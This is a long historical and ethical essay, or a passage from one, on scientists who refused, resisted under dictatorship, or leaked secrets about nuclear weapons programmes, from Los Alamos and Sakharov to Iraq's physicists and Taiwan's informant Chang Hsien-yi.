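Few of the scientists who left Los Alamos after the war did so in protest. Bethe says that they felt they had done their duty, like the soldiers, and wanted to go back to teaching and open research. They disliked secrecy, and in 1946 it was not obvious that the country needed a large weapons effort in peacetime. Teller offered to stay if the laboratory would either pursue the Super on a large scale or test twelve atomic bombs a year. Bradbury could promise neither, so Teller left too. The scientists' motives count against Teller's later claim that Oppenheimer could have kept people there by supporting the Super, because Oppenheimer's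 support would not have reopened the laboratory to foreign colleagues or allowed the scientists to return to teaching.

The exodus gave mixed evidence about what happens when many scientists leave at once. The division lost about three-quarters of its scientists and did not regain its wartime strength until 1950. Bomb production also fell sharply, and the country had only about nine bombs in the spring of 1946. This is evidence against the structural argument, at least in the short term, because the government had money and wanted to keep its monopoly, yet could not fill the posts for several years. In the terms of George's case, the chance of finding a replacement was well below 1.

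It may also have delayed the hydrogen bomb. Bethe denied that there were "three lost years" between 1946 and 1949, because extra theorists would have spent them on the wrong design. But he also said that the weapon needed better atomic bombs first, and that manpower was perhaps the scarcest resource in those years. With more staff, the laboratory could presumably have improved the atomic bomb faster. Limited computing power would still have slowed work on the hydrogen bomb, so my guess is that the gain might have been about a year.

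The effect did not last, partly because the scientists who left went on to train new physicists. The largest graduate programmes in physics had about fifty students before the war and a hundred afterwards, and some had more than two hundred. The professors who had left Los Alamos taught these students, and from 1948 the weapons laboratories hired many of them, so a scientist who left to teach may have supplied several replacements.

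Many of the scientists who had left also returned, at least part time. They had left because the war was over, and their reason for staying away weakened when the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. People who had left on principle might have been harder to persuade to return. But they might have been just as willing to train students, and it would have been difficult to teach nuclear physics only to those who would never use it for weapons.

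### Whether both sides could have held back

Refusals inside one country could do little if the other went ahead, so Fermi and Rabi proposed a pledge that both would make. Bethe thought it could have worked without inspectors, because hydrogen bombs are so complicated that nobody could be confident of a design without testing it. A test of such a powerful weapon would be detectable from abroad, so each side would know at once if the other had cheated. The Advisory Committee had made the same point about testing, and American aircraft had just detected a Soviet test of an ordinary atomic bomb, a much less powerful weapon.

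A test would reveal cheating on the pledge only when the cheater already had a working device, and the honest side would then have to start building from behind. Teller and Bethe mainly disagreed about how dangerous that would be. Teller believed that the American situation would be hopeless if the Russians had the Super first. Bethe replied that the country could retaliate with atomic bombs and would not have to surrender. Later evidence favours him to some extent, since in November 1952 the United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Theoretical research could also have continued under the pledge, as Bethe suggested, which would have shortened the gap.

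Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, similarly judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The United States tested a deliverable hydrogen bomb in March 1954, twenty months before the Soviet Union tested its first true one, and he took this as evidence that there had been time to wait.

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, disagreed about what waiting would have achieved. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his officials already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up. They would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity and exploited it as soon as they could. Sakharov had dealt with some of these officials in person and had no reason to flatter the American advocates of the bomb. He had also joined the Soviet research in 1948, well before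 Truman's decision, which undermines Oppenheimer's prediction that the Russians would not build the bomb if the Americans did not. Oppenheimer had made that prediction to the physicist Luis Alvarez over lunch during the October meeting.

His judgement is most damaging to the majority's plan, which relied on the force of example. It counts less against the pledge, which did not require anyone to trust Stalin. If Sakharov was right, Stalin would have refused to sign, or signed and kept his physicists at work until they were ready to test. Bethe thought a refusal would have been valuable propaganda and would have made American scientists eager to join the programme. In the second case, the United States would have lost its lead but kept a large stock of atomic bombs. Nobody asked Soviet leaders to make the pledge, and it would have prevented the weapon only if they had seen some advantage in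 keeping it.

Another opportunity came in 1952, when a panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the war, advised the State Department to seek a ban on hydrogen bomb tests before the United States carried out its first. Nobody in power supported the idea. Truman wanted to postpone the test of 1 November, but only until after the presidential election a few days later, and he gave that up when his advisers told him that even a short delay would be too wasteful.

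## Refusal under dictatorship: Soviet and Iraqi physicists

American physicists who stayed out of the hydrogen bomb project risked their clearances and sometimes their careers. Soviet physicists had more to fear. In 1938 the secret police arrested Lev Landau, one of the country's best theorists, and held him for a year. The threat of imprisonment clearly reduces what anyone can demand of a scientist, but it is harder to say by how much.

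Duress is usually an excuse rather than a justification, which means that people who act under it do something wrong but it would be unfair to blame them. The statute of the International Criminal Court recognises duress when someone faces a threat of death or serious bodily harm, acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, and does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one avoided. A nuclear weapon can do more harm than the death of one physicist. But a physicist who does calculations for a bomb may hope that nobody ever uses it, and his share in the risk may be small. The excuse covers only what someone does because of the threat, so it does not excuse a scientist who would have done the work willingly.

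### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited the Soviet Union in 1934 and the government refused to let him leave. It built him an institute in Moscow, where he regularly wrote frank letters to Stalin. On the day of Landau's arrest, he wrote to ask for careful treatment of the case. In August 1945 he joined the Special Committee that ran the atomic bomb project under Lavrenti Beria, who had been head of the secret police. Of the committee's nine members, only Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, were scientists.

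Kapitsa asked Stalin in October to release him from the committee, and asked again in November. His second letter compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but cannot read the score. Stalin let him leave in December.

For decades people in the West believed that Kapitsa had refused to make nuclear weapons. JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated this story from returning American scientists. His letters, published in Moscow in 1989, do not support it. In them he complained that Beria did not respect scientists and that the project was copying the Americans when it could have looked for a cheaper and quicker route. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suspects that his talk of resigning was mainly rhetoric and that he was telling Stalin he could run the project better himself. The historian David Holloway, writing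 in The New York Review of Books, agrees that Kapitsa did not oppose a Soviet bomb. Holloway adds that Beria spread the rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and would not work on the bomb, so the story that made him a hero abroad may have started with Beria.

Kapitsa was still punished severely. Beria wanted to arrest him, but Stalin replied, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A commission then condemned the method Kapitsa had invented for producing oxygen, and in August 1946 he lost both his institute and the government agency he ran. He also lost his university post after he missed a celebration of Stalin's seventieth birthday. While in disgrace, he did experiments at his country house and worked on energy beams for shooting down missiles, which suggests that he had no moral objection to weapons. He got his institute back in 1955.

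The bomb project lost an experienced organiser, but there is no sign that it slowed down. Kapitsa had wanted to concentrate on one method of making the bomb, but Kurchatov pursued several at once, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Kapitsa survived because Stalin chose to protect him, and another scientist could not have counted on the same protection.

### Landau does as little as he can

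Landau worked at Kapitsa's institute, where his group did calculations for the bomb. A KGB report of December 1957 describes his attitude, drawing on informers and hidden microphones. *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (Bukovsky Archive, 2017) gives the report in an unverified translation. In January 1953, when the Soviet press was accusing Jewish doctors of plotting to murder the country's leaders, Landau told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish. The secret work gave him some influence, but he called himself "an educated slave".

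According to the same report, Landau had decided by 1952 to do as little as possible, and thought that anyone who wanted to avoid nuclear work should do so very carefully. But the KGB also noted that he carried out his assigned tasks in good faith. His group did calculations for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953. When its results conflicted with those of a rival team, officials ordered the rivals to adopt the method Landau's group used. Doing a calculation badly on purpose may be harder than it sounds for a very good physicist, particularly when another team is checking it.

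Isaak Khalatnikov, who worked on the bomb with Landau, remembered Landau saying after Stalin's death in March 1953 that he was no longer afraid and would not do such work again. Hohenberg (2013), in *From the Atomic Bomb to the Landau Institute*, a review of Khalatnikov's memoir, wonders what else Khalatnikov was leaving out, but the KGB file supports his account of Landau's refusal. In March 1955 the official in charge of nuclear work summoned Landau and asked him to return. Landau agreed only to occasional discussions, which he had no intention of holding. The KGB thought he also refused because he wanted to travel abroad, which secret work would have made harder. That November the Soviet Union successfully tested a more advanced hydrogen bomb.

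Landau had a good excuse. He worked because he was afraid, tried to do no more than his safety required, and stopped when the danger eased. He also needed an excuse more than most of his colleagues did, because he could hardly argue that the Soviet system deserved a hydrogen bomb. He told friends that it had been fascist for as long as he had known it, since 1937.

The bomb protected other physicists too. The Independent's *Obituary* of Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, quotes Landau's remark that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. In 1952, when a naval newspaper attacked Einstein's theories as reactionary, eleven physicists, including Landau, warned Beria that atomic technology depended on relativity and quantum theory, and the threatened purge never came. Soviet geneticists had nothing comparable to offer, and the government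 had already ruined their science. A physicist who refused to work on weapons therefore gave up some protection for himself and his colleagues, although the physicists' successes also strengthened the government that threatened them.

### Sakharov's reasons

Andrei Sakharov twice turned down invitations to leave pure physics for weapons work, in 1946 and 1947. In 1948, when he was 27, the government assigned him to a group studying the hydrogen bomb, and as he put it, "nobody bothered to ask my consent". Within about two months he had thought of the "layer cake", which alternated fusion fuel with uranium around an atomic bomb. Beria later ordered him to move to the closed city where the country designed its weapons, and refusing was impossible. sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* quotes his memory of prisoners passing his curtained windows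 every morning in long grey lines, with guard dogs at their heels.

The order explains why Sakharov joined the bomb project but not how hard he worked, since a physicist cannot have original ideas on command. He was also willing to refuse powerful people. In 1948 he told a KGB general that he would not join the Communist Party because he thought some of its past actions were wrong, including the mass arrests of innocent people. He worked hard on the bomb because he had come to believe that peace required a balance of power and that an American monopoly would be dangerous. Later he doubted his own reasons. When Stalin died, Sakharov had written to his wife about Stalin's humanity. Looking back, he said that he had invested so much in the work that he needed to create "an illusory world, to justify myself".

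Sakharov never claimed that duress excused him, and he did not repent either. *Sakharov in His Own Words*, a review of his *Memoirs* by his friends Eisenhower and Sagdeev, found no remorse about the hydrogen bomb. To the embarrassment of many admirers, he felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer in their dispute, partly because he was sure that Stalin would have exploited any American restraint. If he was right about the balance of power, he has a justification and does not need an excuse. But he also helped strengthen a brutal government, and a balance of power does nothing for the people in its labour camps.

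The test of November 1955 disturbed Sakharov. Its shock wave collapsed a trench and a ceiling, killing a soldier and a small girl. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast that their devices should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had commanded the test, answered with an obscene joke implying that scientists should make the bomb and leave the aiming to others. Sakharov did not hold himself personally responsible for the two deaths, but wrote that he "could not escape a feeling of complicity".

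### Ten thousand people per megaton

Fallout from tests troubled Sakharov more. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958), he estimated how many people each test would eventually harm. Neutrons from any nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years and enters everyone's body. This happens even with a "clean" hydrogen bomb that produces little other fallout.

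He assumed that there is no safe dose, so the harm depends on the total radiation people receive, however thinly it is spread. One megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT) would add a total of 0.00075 roentgens per person over the time the carbon takes to decay. He multiplied this by a future population of 30 billion and by a risk of about three serious illnesses or early deaths per 10,000 people for each roentgen. This gave about 6,600 victims per megaton over some 8,000 years. Strontium and caesium brought the total to about 10,000 per megaton, so the 50 megatons that he thought had been tested by then would harm half a million people.

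Defenders of testing said that cosmic rays gave people larger doses and that cars killed people too. Sakharov replied that existing suffering was no reason to add more. He also said that car accidents result from individual carelessness, for which somebody is legally responsible, while the harm from a test is certain. Like Glover's bandits, the testers were doing real harm in portions so small that nobody could ever prove a particular bomb had caused a particular death.

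Sakharov's estimate has held up well. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) applies modern figures to the 440 megatons that all countries exploded in the atmosphere up to 1980, and estimates that carbon-14 will cause 1.3 to 5.2 million serious health effects. Scaling up Sakharov's figure gives about 3 million, which falls within that range because he assumed too many future people but too low a risk of cancer. Both calculations assume that harm is proportional to dose even when doses are tiny, and the extra cases will be too few to show up in health statistics. Sakharov also expected a good deal of hereditary damage, but researchers have found no clear hereditary damage in the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors.

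There is no evidence that Sakharov's paper changed policy. Khrushchev had announced a halt to Soviet tests in March 1958 and challenged the West to do the same, so the paper's argument suited him. He personally approved a popular version for readers abroad. Hardly anyone in the West noticed either article, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September.

### Khrushchev, the big bomb and the test ban

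The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of 1958. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists that Soviet tests would resume. Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons and damage the disarmament talks. At dinner Khrushchev lectured him for half an hour in front of the other guests. "Leave politics to us," he said, adding that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov.

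The tests went ahead, and Sakharov led the design of the largest bomb ever exploded. It could have yielded more than 100 megatons, but it yielded about 57 when it was tested that October. The admiring site sakharov.space credits him with the decision to halve its power to limit the fallout. By his own formula, the carbon-14 from that test would harm about 380,000 people, and the full version would have harmed at least 280,000 more. If the decision was really his, the reduction may be the clearest benefit of his staying in the programme. But he also helped to build the bomb, and another designer might have halved its power too, since nobody in Moscow wanted heavy fallout on Soviet territory.

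In 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a test that he considered pointless duplication. Two rival laboratories had designed nearly identical warheads, and he offered to give up his own laboratory's test if the other team's bomb worked. It worked, but the ministry scheduled the second test anyway. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, without success, and the minister secretly moved the explosion forward by several hours so that he could not interfere. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He had used all the influence of a privileged insider on a narrow technical question where the military had little to lose, and the test still went ahead.

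Sakharov had more success the next year. Negotiations for a complete test ban were stuck over how to detect underground explosions. Viktor Adamsky, one of Sakharov's subordinates, suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. Sakharov used his connections to get the proposal to the leadership quickly. Khrushchev publicly offered such a ban on 2 July 1963, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August.

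Sakharov was proud of his part, and von Hippel writes that this time the leadership listened to him, but von Hippel's only source is Sakharov's memoirs. President Eisenhower had already proposed banning atmospheric tests first, and Khrushchev had turned him down. Since then, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and people all over the world were protesting against fallout. Adamsky and Sakharov may have led Khrushchev to make the offer sooner, but nobody has shown that he would not have made it without them. Even a small effect could have mattered, because the Soviet Union and the United States exploded 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962. By Sakharov's figures, another year at that pace would have harmed more than a million people.

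### Missile defence and the advice of 1987

Sakharov lost his clearance in 1968, after foreign newspapers published his essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. He took up the cause of political prisoners. In 1980, after he condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986.

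By then arms control had stalled again, because President Reagan wanted a defence against missiles, the "Star Wars" programme, and Gorbachev refused to cut nuclear weapons unless Reagan accepted limits on it. At a scientists' forum in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov argued that the defence would never have much military value, so the Soviet Union should agree to cuts without waiting for those limits. Soviet strategists there criticised him heavily. About two weeks later, on 26 February, the Politburo decided to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles in Europe. The treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan signed that year eliminated about 2,700 missiles.

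von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, had helped to organise the forum and presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev at the Kremlin. This is the best-documented of Sakharov's interventions, because the man who made the decision wrote about it. In a book published later that year, Gorbachev said that the forum had made a great impression on him and that he had discussed it with the Politburo before the decision. But he credited the forum as a whole. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged the same step in a memo the day before the Politburo met, and scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov had already persuaded him that cheap countermeasures could defeat any American defence. The KGB had also secretly recorded Sakharov discussing the idea at home, and someone underlined parts of the transcript. The underlined passages that von Hippel describes concern such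 things as the power of Soviet warheads, and none of them is about separating the two issues.

I think Sakharov strengthened a case that was already close to winning. Because he was a famous dissident who had just returned from exile, he could recommend a concession without anyone suspecting him of flattering the leadership. The leader also wanted to hear his views in 1987, although Sakharov had been much closer to power in 1961.

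### Al-Shahristani and Jafar

Hussain al-Shahristani, who had studied in London and Toronto, was a senior scientist at Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission in the late 1970s, when the country's nuclear programme was officially civilian. The security police arrested him in December 1979, a few months after Saddam Hussein became president, accused him of links with the Shia opposition, and tortured him for about three weeks. By his account, Saddam's half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti visited him in 1980 and asked him to help build a bomb. He refused, and stayed in prison, for years in solitary confinement, until he escaped during the Gulf War in early 1991. According to the documented sequence, the arrest came first and the refusal helped to keep him in prison, though people often say that Saddam jailed him for refusing.

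Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist trained in Britain, spoke up for al-Shahristani, and the government detained him too, from early 1980 until September 1981. Accounts differ on how badly it treated him. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, the French-built reactor at the centre of the programme. After his release Jafar led a secret effort to enrich uranium for a weapon, mainly with large electromagnets, a method the Manhattan Project had used.

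The programme lost al-Shahristani for good and Jafar for about twenty months. Neither loss can have delayed it much, because Iraq had no large, organised bomb project before the Israeli attack. Losing Jafar after 1981 would have mattered more, since few Iraqis understood the physics of the magnets as he did. Even with him and several thousand staff, Iraq had no bomb by January 1991. Its magnets had produced little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium, almost all of it enriched far too little for a weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also rushed to make one bomb from the fuel of its research reactors, but the war interrupted this. Inspectors later judged that Iraq had been close to mastering several of the main steps.

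If Jafar had kept refusing, Iraq would probably have been further from a bomb, and the Gulf War would have stopped its weapons programme anyway. But nobody could have known that in 1981. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, a delay of two or three years might have decided whether he had a bomb in the mid-1990s.

### What an excused scientist still owes

Al-Shahristani proved that a scientist could refuse, but his example does not make refusal a duty. People admire him because he did more than anyone had a right to ask. Another scientist could reasonably give in to the same threat, especially after seeing what happened to a colleague.

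Duress therefore gives Jafar a strong excuse for agreeing in 1981. If he could safely have done less, it is a weaker excuse for the way he led the programme over the next ten years. Outsiders can hardly tell whether he could. Slow work would have been easier to hide in a junior post than at the head of the programme, and Saddam remained dangerous throughout. If, after the Israeli attack, Jafar came to think Iraq needed the bomb, he was no longer acting only from fear, and he would have to justify giving a nuclear weapon to a ruler who was already using chemical weapons on Iranians and Kurds.

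Even if a scientist had an excuse for working on a weapon, his inside knowledge of it still gives him duties afterward, though he may wait to act on them until it is reasonably safe. Landau did little more than stop working on the bomb, which was the least he owed. Sakharov did far more, and spent nearly seven years in exile for it. In 1991 Jafar told international inspectors that Iraq had never had a weapons programme. He was still living under Saddam, so duress may excuse the lie. He no longer had that excuse after the government fell in 2003, and he published an account of the programme with a former colleague, Numan al-Niaimi.

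## Scientists who gave secrets to another government: Los Alamos and Taiwan

Giving away a weapons programme's secrets can do much more than refusing to work on it, which removes only one scientist. While working on the American atomic bomb, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall told the Soviet Union how to build one, which helped it get the bomb sooner. Four decades later Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in Taiwan's secret nuclear programme, told the United States about it, and the Americans shut it down before Taiwan could get a bomb. All three men acted without their colleagues' knowledge.

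### Why Fuchs and Hall did it

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student in 1932, narrowly escaped the Gestapo the next year, and fled to England. Rudolf Peierls hired him for bomb research in 1941, and by 1942 he was passing secrets to Soviet agents. He worked at Los Alamos from 1944 until June 1946.

In his confession of January 1950, Fuchs said that he had begun with "complete confidence in Russian policy" and had believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight each other to the death. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) quotes this passage, along with his courier's story that Fuchs refused an offer of $1,500. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes Fuchs's description of keeping his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called a "controlled schizophrenia".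 After the war he came to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did, but he still expected it to build a new world, in which he would one day tell its leaders where they had gone wrong.

Hall was 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union. The FBI strongly suspected this by the 1950s, but he had used a different courier from Fuchs and the evidence was weak, so nobody charged him. He explained himself only in the 1990s, when he said he had feared an American monopoly of the bomb and thought a balance of power would be safer. Wellerstein distrusts this explanation, because it was easier to give in 1997 than in 1944, and suspects that ego was a large part of Hall's motive.

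Hall may not have invented this reason in old age, since other people gave it much earlier. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied in Canada, said he had decided in early 1945 that atomic energy must not be confined to the United States. David Greenglass, a Los Alamos technician, testified that two great powers with the bomb would offset each other. The physicist Martin Deutsch remembered worrying at Los Alamos that America would keep the bomb secret and then "start pushing the Russians around". But Deutsch gave away no secrets, so this fear alone cannot explain what Hall did.

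### How much time the Soviet Union saved

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union are between one and two years. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, estimate that Fuchs's information saved one or perhaps two years. An official Russian television programme claimed in 1993 that he had saved at least two. The Federation of American Scientists cites a figure of about two years for all the atomic spies together, and thinks that without them the first Soviet test would have come in the early 1950s instead of 1949.

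The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how quickly Soviet physicists would have built a bomb on their own. After Hiroshima, General Groves expected them to need at least ten years. The spies saved them about six years by that forecast, but none by the Franck Report's forecast of three or four years. Groves's head of security thought Groves had underestimated the Soviet economy.

Soviet scientists also had their own bomb design, which later proved workable. Stalin chose to test a copy of the American one first, apparently because he was in a hurry and it was known to work. How much time this saved depends on how soon the scientists could have made their own design reliable. Spies could not supply uranium or build reactors, and that work took years regardless of what the Soviet Union knew about bomb design.

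National pride and professional rivalry also affect the figures. In the 1990s retired Soviet intelligence officers publicized their successes, while physicists had reason to stress their own work. Hall's share is especially hard to estimate because he and Fuchs reported on the same project, so his information may have been most useful for checking Fuchs's.

### What Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb

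Most of what Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union about the hydrogen bomb was wrong, because the American design he knew was flawed. He attended the secret Los Alamos conference that reviewed Teller's original design in April 1946, four years before calculations discredited it. In a secret 1952 memorandum, which Hirsch and Mathews got partly declassified, Hans Bethe wrote that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. He added that if the Russians had followed it, "we can only be happy", because they would have wasted much effort.

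The Soviets wasted some time on the borrowed hydrogen bomb design. According to *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), a group under Yakov Zeldovich worked on it until the end of 1953, more than three years after the Americans had found that it was a dead end.

Gorelik also shows that the leak was more dangerous than Bethe supposed. Teller had objected in 1952 that the successful design was a fairly small change from ideas known to people at the 1946 conference. A report that Fuchs gave the Soviets in 1948 contained one useful idea, but Zeldovich missed its importance. In March 1949 Beria refused to let the head of Andrei Sakharov's group see the intelligence. Gorelik thinks Sakharov would have grasped the idea if the group had seen it. The report had also prompted Stalin to expand the work, so the government assigned Sakharov to it in June 1948. The plan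 Fuchs had sent was a bad one, and Sakharov found a better one after he joined.

### Chang Hsien-yi and the end of Taiwan's programme

After China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, Taiwan's government, which feared an attack, began secret weapons work under cover of civilian nuclear research. It wanted the ability to make bombs at short notice more than it wanted a stockpile. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute in 1985 to be ready to produce weapons within three to six months, because the army did not think it could hold out against China for longer than that.

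The government had sent Chang, an army officer, to the United States for nuclear training. He told Cheung, in an interview in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, that the students all knew what they were really there to learn and were rather excited about it. He came home in 1977, led work on simulating nuclear explosions by computer, and rose to be deputy director of the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. He agreed to talk to the CIA in 1980 and became a regular informant in 1984, although Lo and Chung, in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, date the first contact to 1982. Every few months he met a case officer in Taipei, answered questions and told the officer what he knew of the institute's plans. The CIA also asked him to photograph documents.

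Chang's explanations are not all consistent. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he seems to have begun doubting the programme after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but by then he had been informing on it for two years. Cheung's version, in which Chernobyl strengthened a conviction he already had, is more plausible. Chang also says he believed the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping, who had threatened force if Taiwan got the bomb. At a book launch in Taipei, he said he had feared "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons" (Taipei Times, 2017). He told the BBC that the most important reason he agreed to help was that the CIA took great trouble to assure him of his safety. This unheroic admission makes the rest of his account easier to believe. He could have had a moral objection and still have needed protection before acting on it.

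In January 1988 Chang sent his wife and children on holiday to Japan and flew to the United States the next day on a passport the CIA had arranged. His wife learned from a letter in Tokyo that they would never go home. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) explains that Chang's information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could have traced it to him. Taipei newspapers reported that he had taken confidential blueprints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), but Chang says he carried no documents when he left.

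President Chiang Ching-kuo died that same month, and Lee Teng-hui succeeded him. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how American officials visited the institute and found a facility for extracting plutonium, which broke Taiwan's earlier promises. Washington pressed Lee to dismantle it and close the research reactor that supplied the plutonium. Lee gave President Reagan written guarantees. Taiwan sent the United States the heavy water that the reactor needed, and fifty lorries brought concrete to fill the secret plant.

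The BBC reports that Taiwan was believed to be only a year or two from a bomb. It might have been, if everything had gone well, but the plant was unfinished and Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. By late 1988 the United States no longer had serious concerns about the programme.

### What Chang added to American pressure

The United States already had power over Taiwan's nuclear research before Chang told it anything. In 1976, 1977 and 1978, the Americans confronted the government over secret work, sent inspection teams and made it change its research. Chiang, then premier, complained that they treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Taiwan accepted this because it relied on the United States for arms, reactor fuel and protection from China. But Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History* points out that Washington was withdrawing its troops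 and recognising Beijing in the same years, which gave Taiwan a stronger reason to want a bomb.

Taiwan's government kept making promises and then breaking them. American pressure could not work until someone found out that Taiwan was cheating, and the physicist David Albright, who studied the programme, told Cheung that its cover stories were "unbelievably good". Albright thinks Chang was the most important informant because he gave Washington evidence that Taiwan could not deny. But Chang says the Americans had all the evidence and just needed someone to corroborate it. Chang has reason to play down what he did, because many of his compatriots call him a traitor. Albright co-wrote a book praising him as a patriot and may be inclined to make more of his role.

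The Americans would probably have discovered the plant without Chang. They and international inspectors had caught Taiwan several times in the 1970s, and Albright's book suggests that they had another spy then. But they might have found the plant a year or more later, after Taiwan had separated plutonium and perhaps after General Hau had taken power. Reagan's officials feared that Hau would seize control when Chiang died, so Chang's earlier warning could have mattered a great deal.

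The evidence would have achieved much less without American pressure. Mordechai Vanunu exposed Israel's secret nuclear programme to the British press in 1986. Israeli agents kidnapped him, he spent years in prison, and Israel kept its weapons. Israel, like Taiwan, depended on American support, but Washington did not use that support to make it disarm. The United States could stop Taiwan's programme and strongly wanted to, because a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked American relations with China or started a war.

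### Why a successor cannot undo a leak

The older chemist told George that another man would do the work if he refused. That argument did not apply to Chang, because replacing a scientist does not take back what he has told another government. Taiwan's institute could appoint an equally good deputy director, but the Americans would still know about the plant. Los Alamos replaced Fuchs easily enough, but the Soviet Union still had his reports. The same was true of Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989 and told the British about the Soviet biological weapons programme.

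If one scientist keeps a secret, another might leak it. If Fuchs had kept quiet, Moscow would still have heard from Hall and Greenglass, although Greenglass understood far less. A leak can also lose its value as other people discover the secret for themselves, which is why even Fuchs saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. Chang's information had a more lasting effect because the Americans used it to close a reactor.

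Passing secrets to another government gives one scientist a great deal of power but little control over the result. Fuchs could not decide what Stalin did with the bomb, and once Chang had informed the CIA, the US government decided what happened to Taiwan's programme.

### Whether anyone may decide this alone

Jeremy Stone, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' essay, calls such people "arrogators" because they took for themselves a decision that belonged to their political community and lied to carry it out. He also applies the word to Edward Teller, whom he accuses of exaggerating to get the weapons he wanted. But he praises German physicists who, he believes, quietly played down the atomic bomb to keep it from Hitler, though many historians doubt that they did this on purpose. If he is right to praise them, whether a scientist's deception is wrong depends on which government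 is deceived and why.

Hardly anyone would blame a German who had betrayed his country by warning the Allies about a Nazi bomb. This example conflicts with the view of Wang Ting-yu, a politician in Taiwan's ruling party, who told the BBC that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven", whatever one's political views.

A better argument against acting alone is that one person's mistake can give away a secret, even if everyone else judges well. Suppose that a hundred people know a secret, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that he ought to give it away. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It suggests that a scientist who is tempted to leak should ask why nobody else has, and what colleagues who know the same facts would support.

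Fuchs and Hall do badly on this test. Deutsch recalled that most people at Los Alamos thought the Russians should be told that the bomb existed. The scientific panel that advised on its use also recommended telling them, but almost nobody proposed sending them the design.

It is harder to apply to Chang, because under martial law he could not safely have asked his colleagues. The physicist Wu Ta-you, an adviser to President Chiang Kai-shek, had already argued from inside the government in 1967 against a Defence Ministry plan to produce plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits him with persuading Chiang to drop the plan, but Taiwan bought the research reactor from Canada two years later and the programme continued. Some in the military called Wu a traitor too, although he had only advised the president.

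Chang was also exposing a government that nobody had freely elected and was breaking written promises to its main ally. This makes his case much stronger than that of Fuchs, who gave bomb secrets to a dictatorship. Still, Taiwan's people had no more say in the American decision than in their own government's. Since Taiwan became a democracy, some of its presidents have hinted at restarting the programme, and Washington has quickly objected each time.

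### Judging by results that nobody could foresee

Stone thinks the atomic spies made little difference. They feared that America would attack the Soviet Union while it had no bomb, and the fear had some basis. In 1949 David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that a leading congressman's talk came down to destroying the Russians before they could strike first. But America did not attack, and the Soviet bomb did not stop American leaders from threatening to use nuclear weapons in Korea. Stone allows that Stalin might have delayed the Korean War if he had not had the bomb. If so, the spying had a terrible consequence that Fuchs and Hall could not have predicted.

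The consequences of Chang's decision also keep changing. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, argues that the case for closing the programme looks weaker now that Taiwan is a democracy, China is much stronger and American protection is less certain. Alexander Huang, a Taiwanese strategist, calls Chang a traitor because the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. Albright replies that they would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led the United States to withdraw its support. Many people will judge Chang by whether China eventually invades, but that would be weak evidence of whether he decided well in the 1980s.

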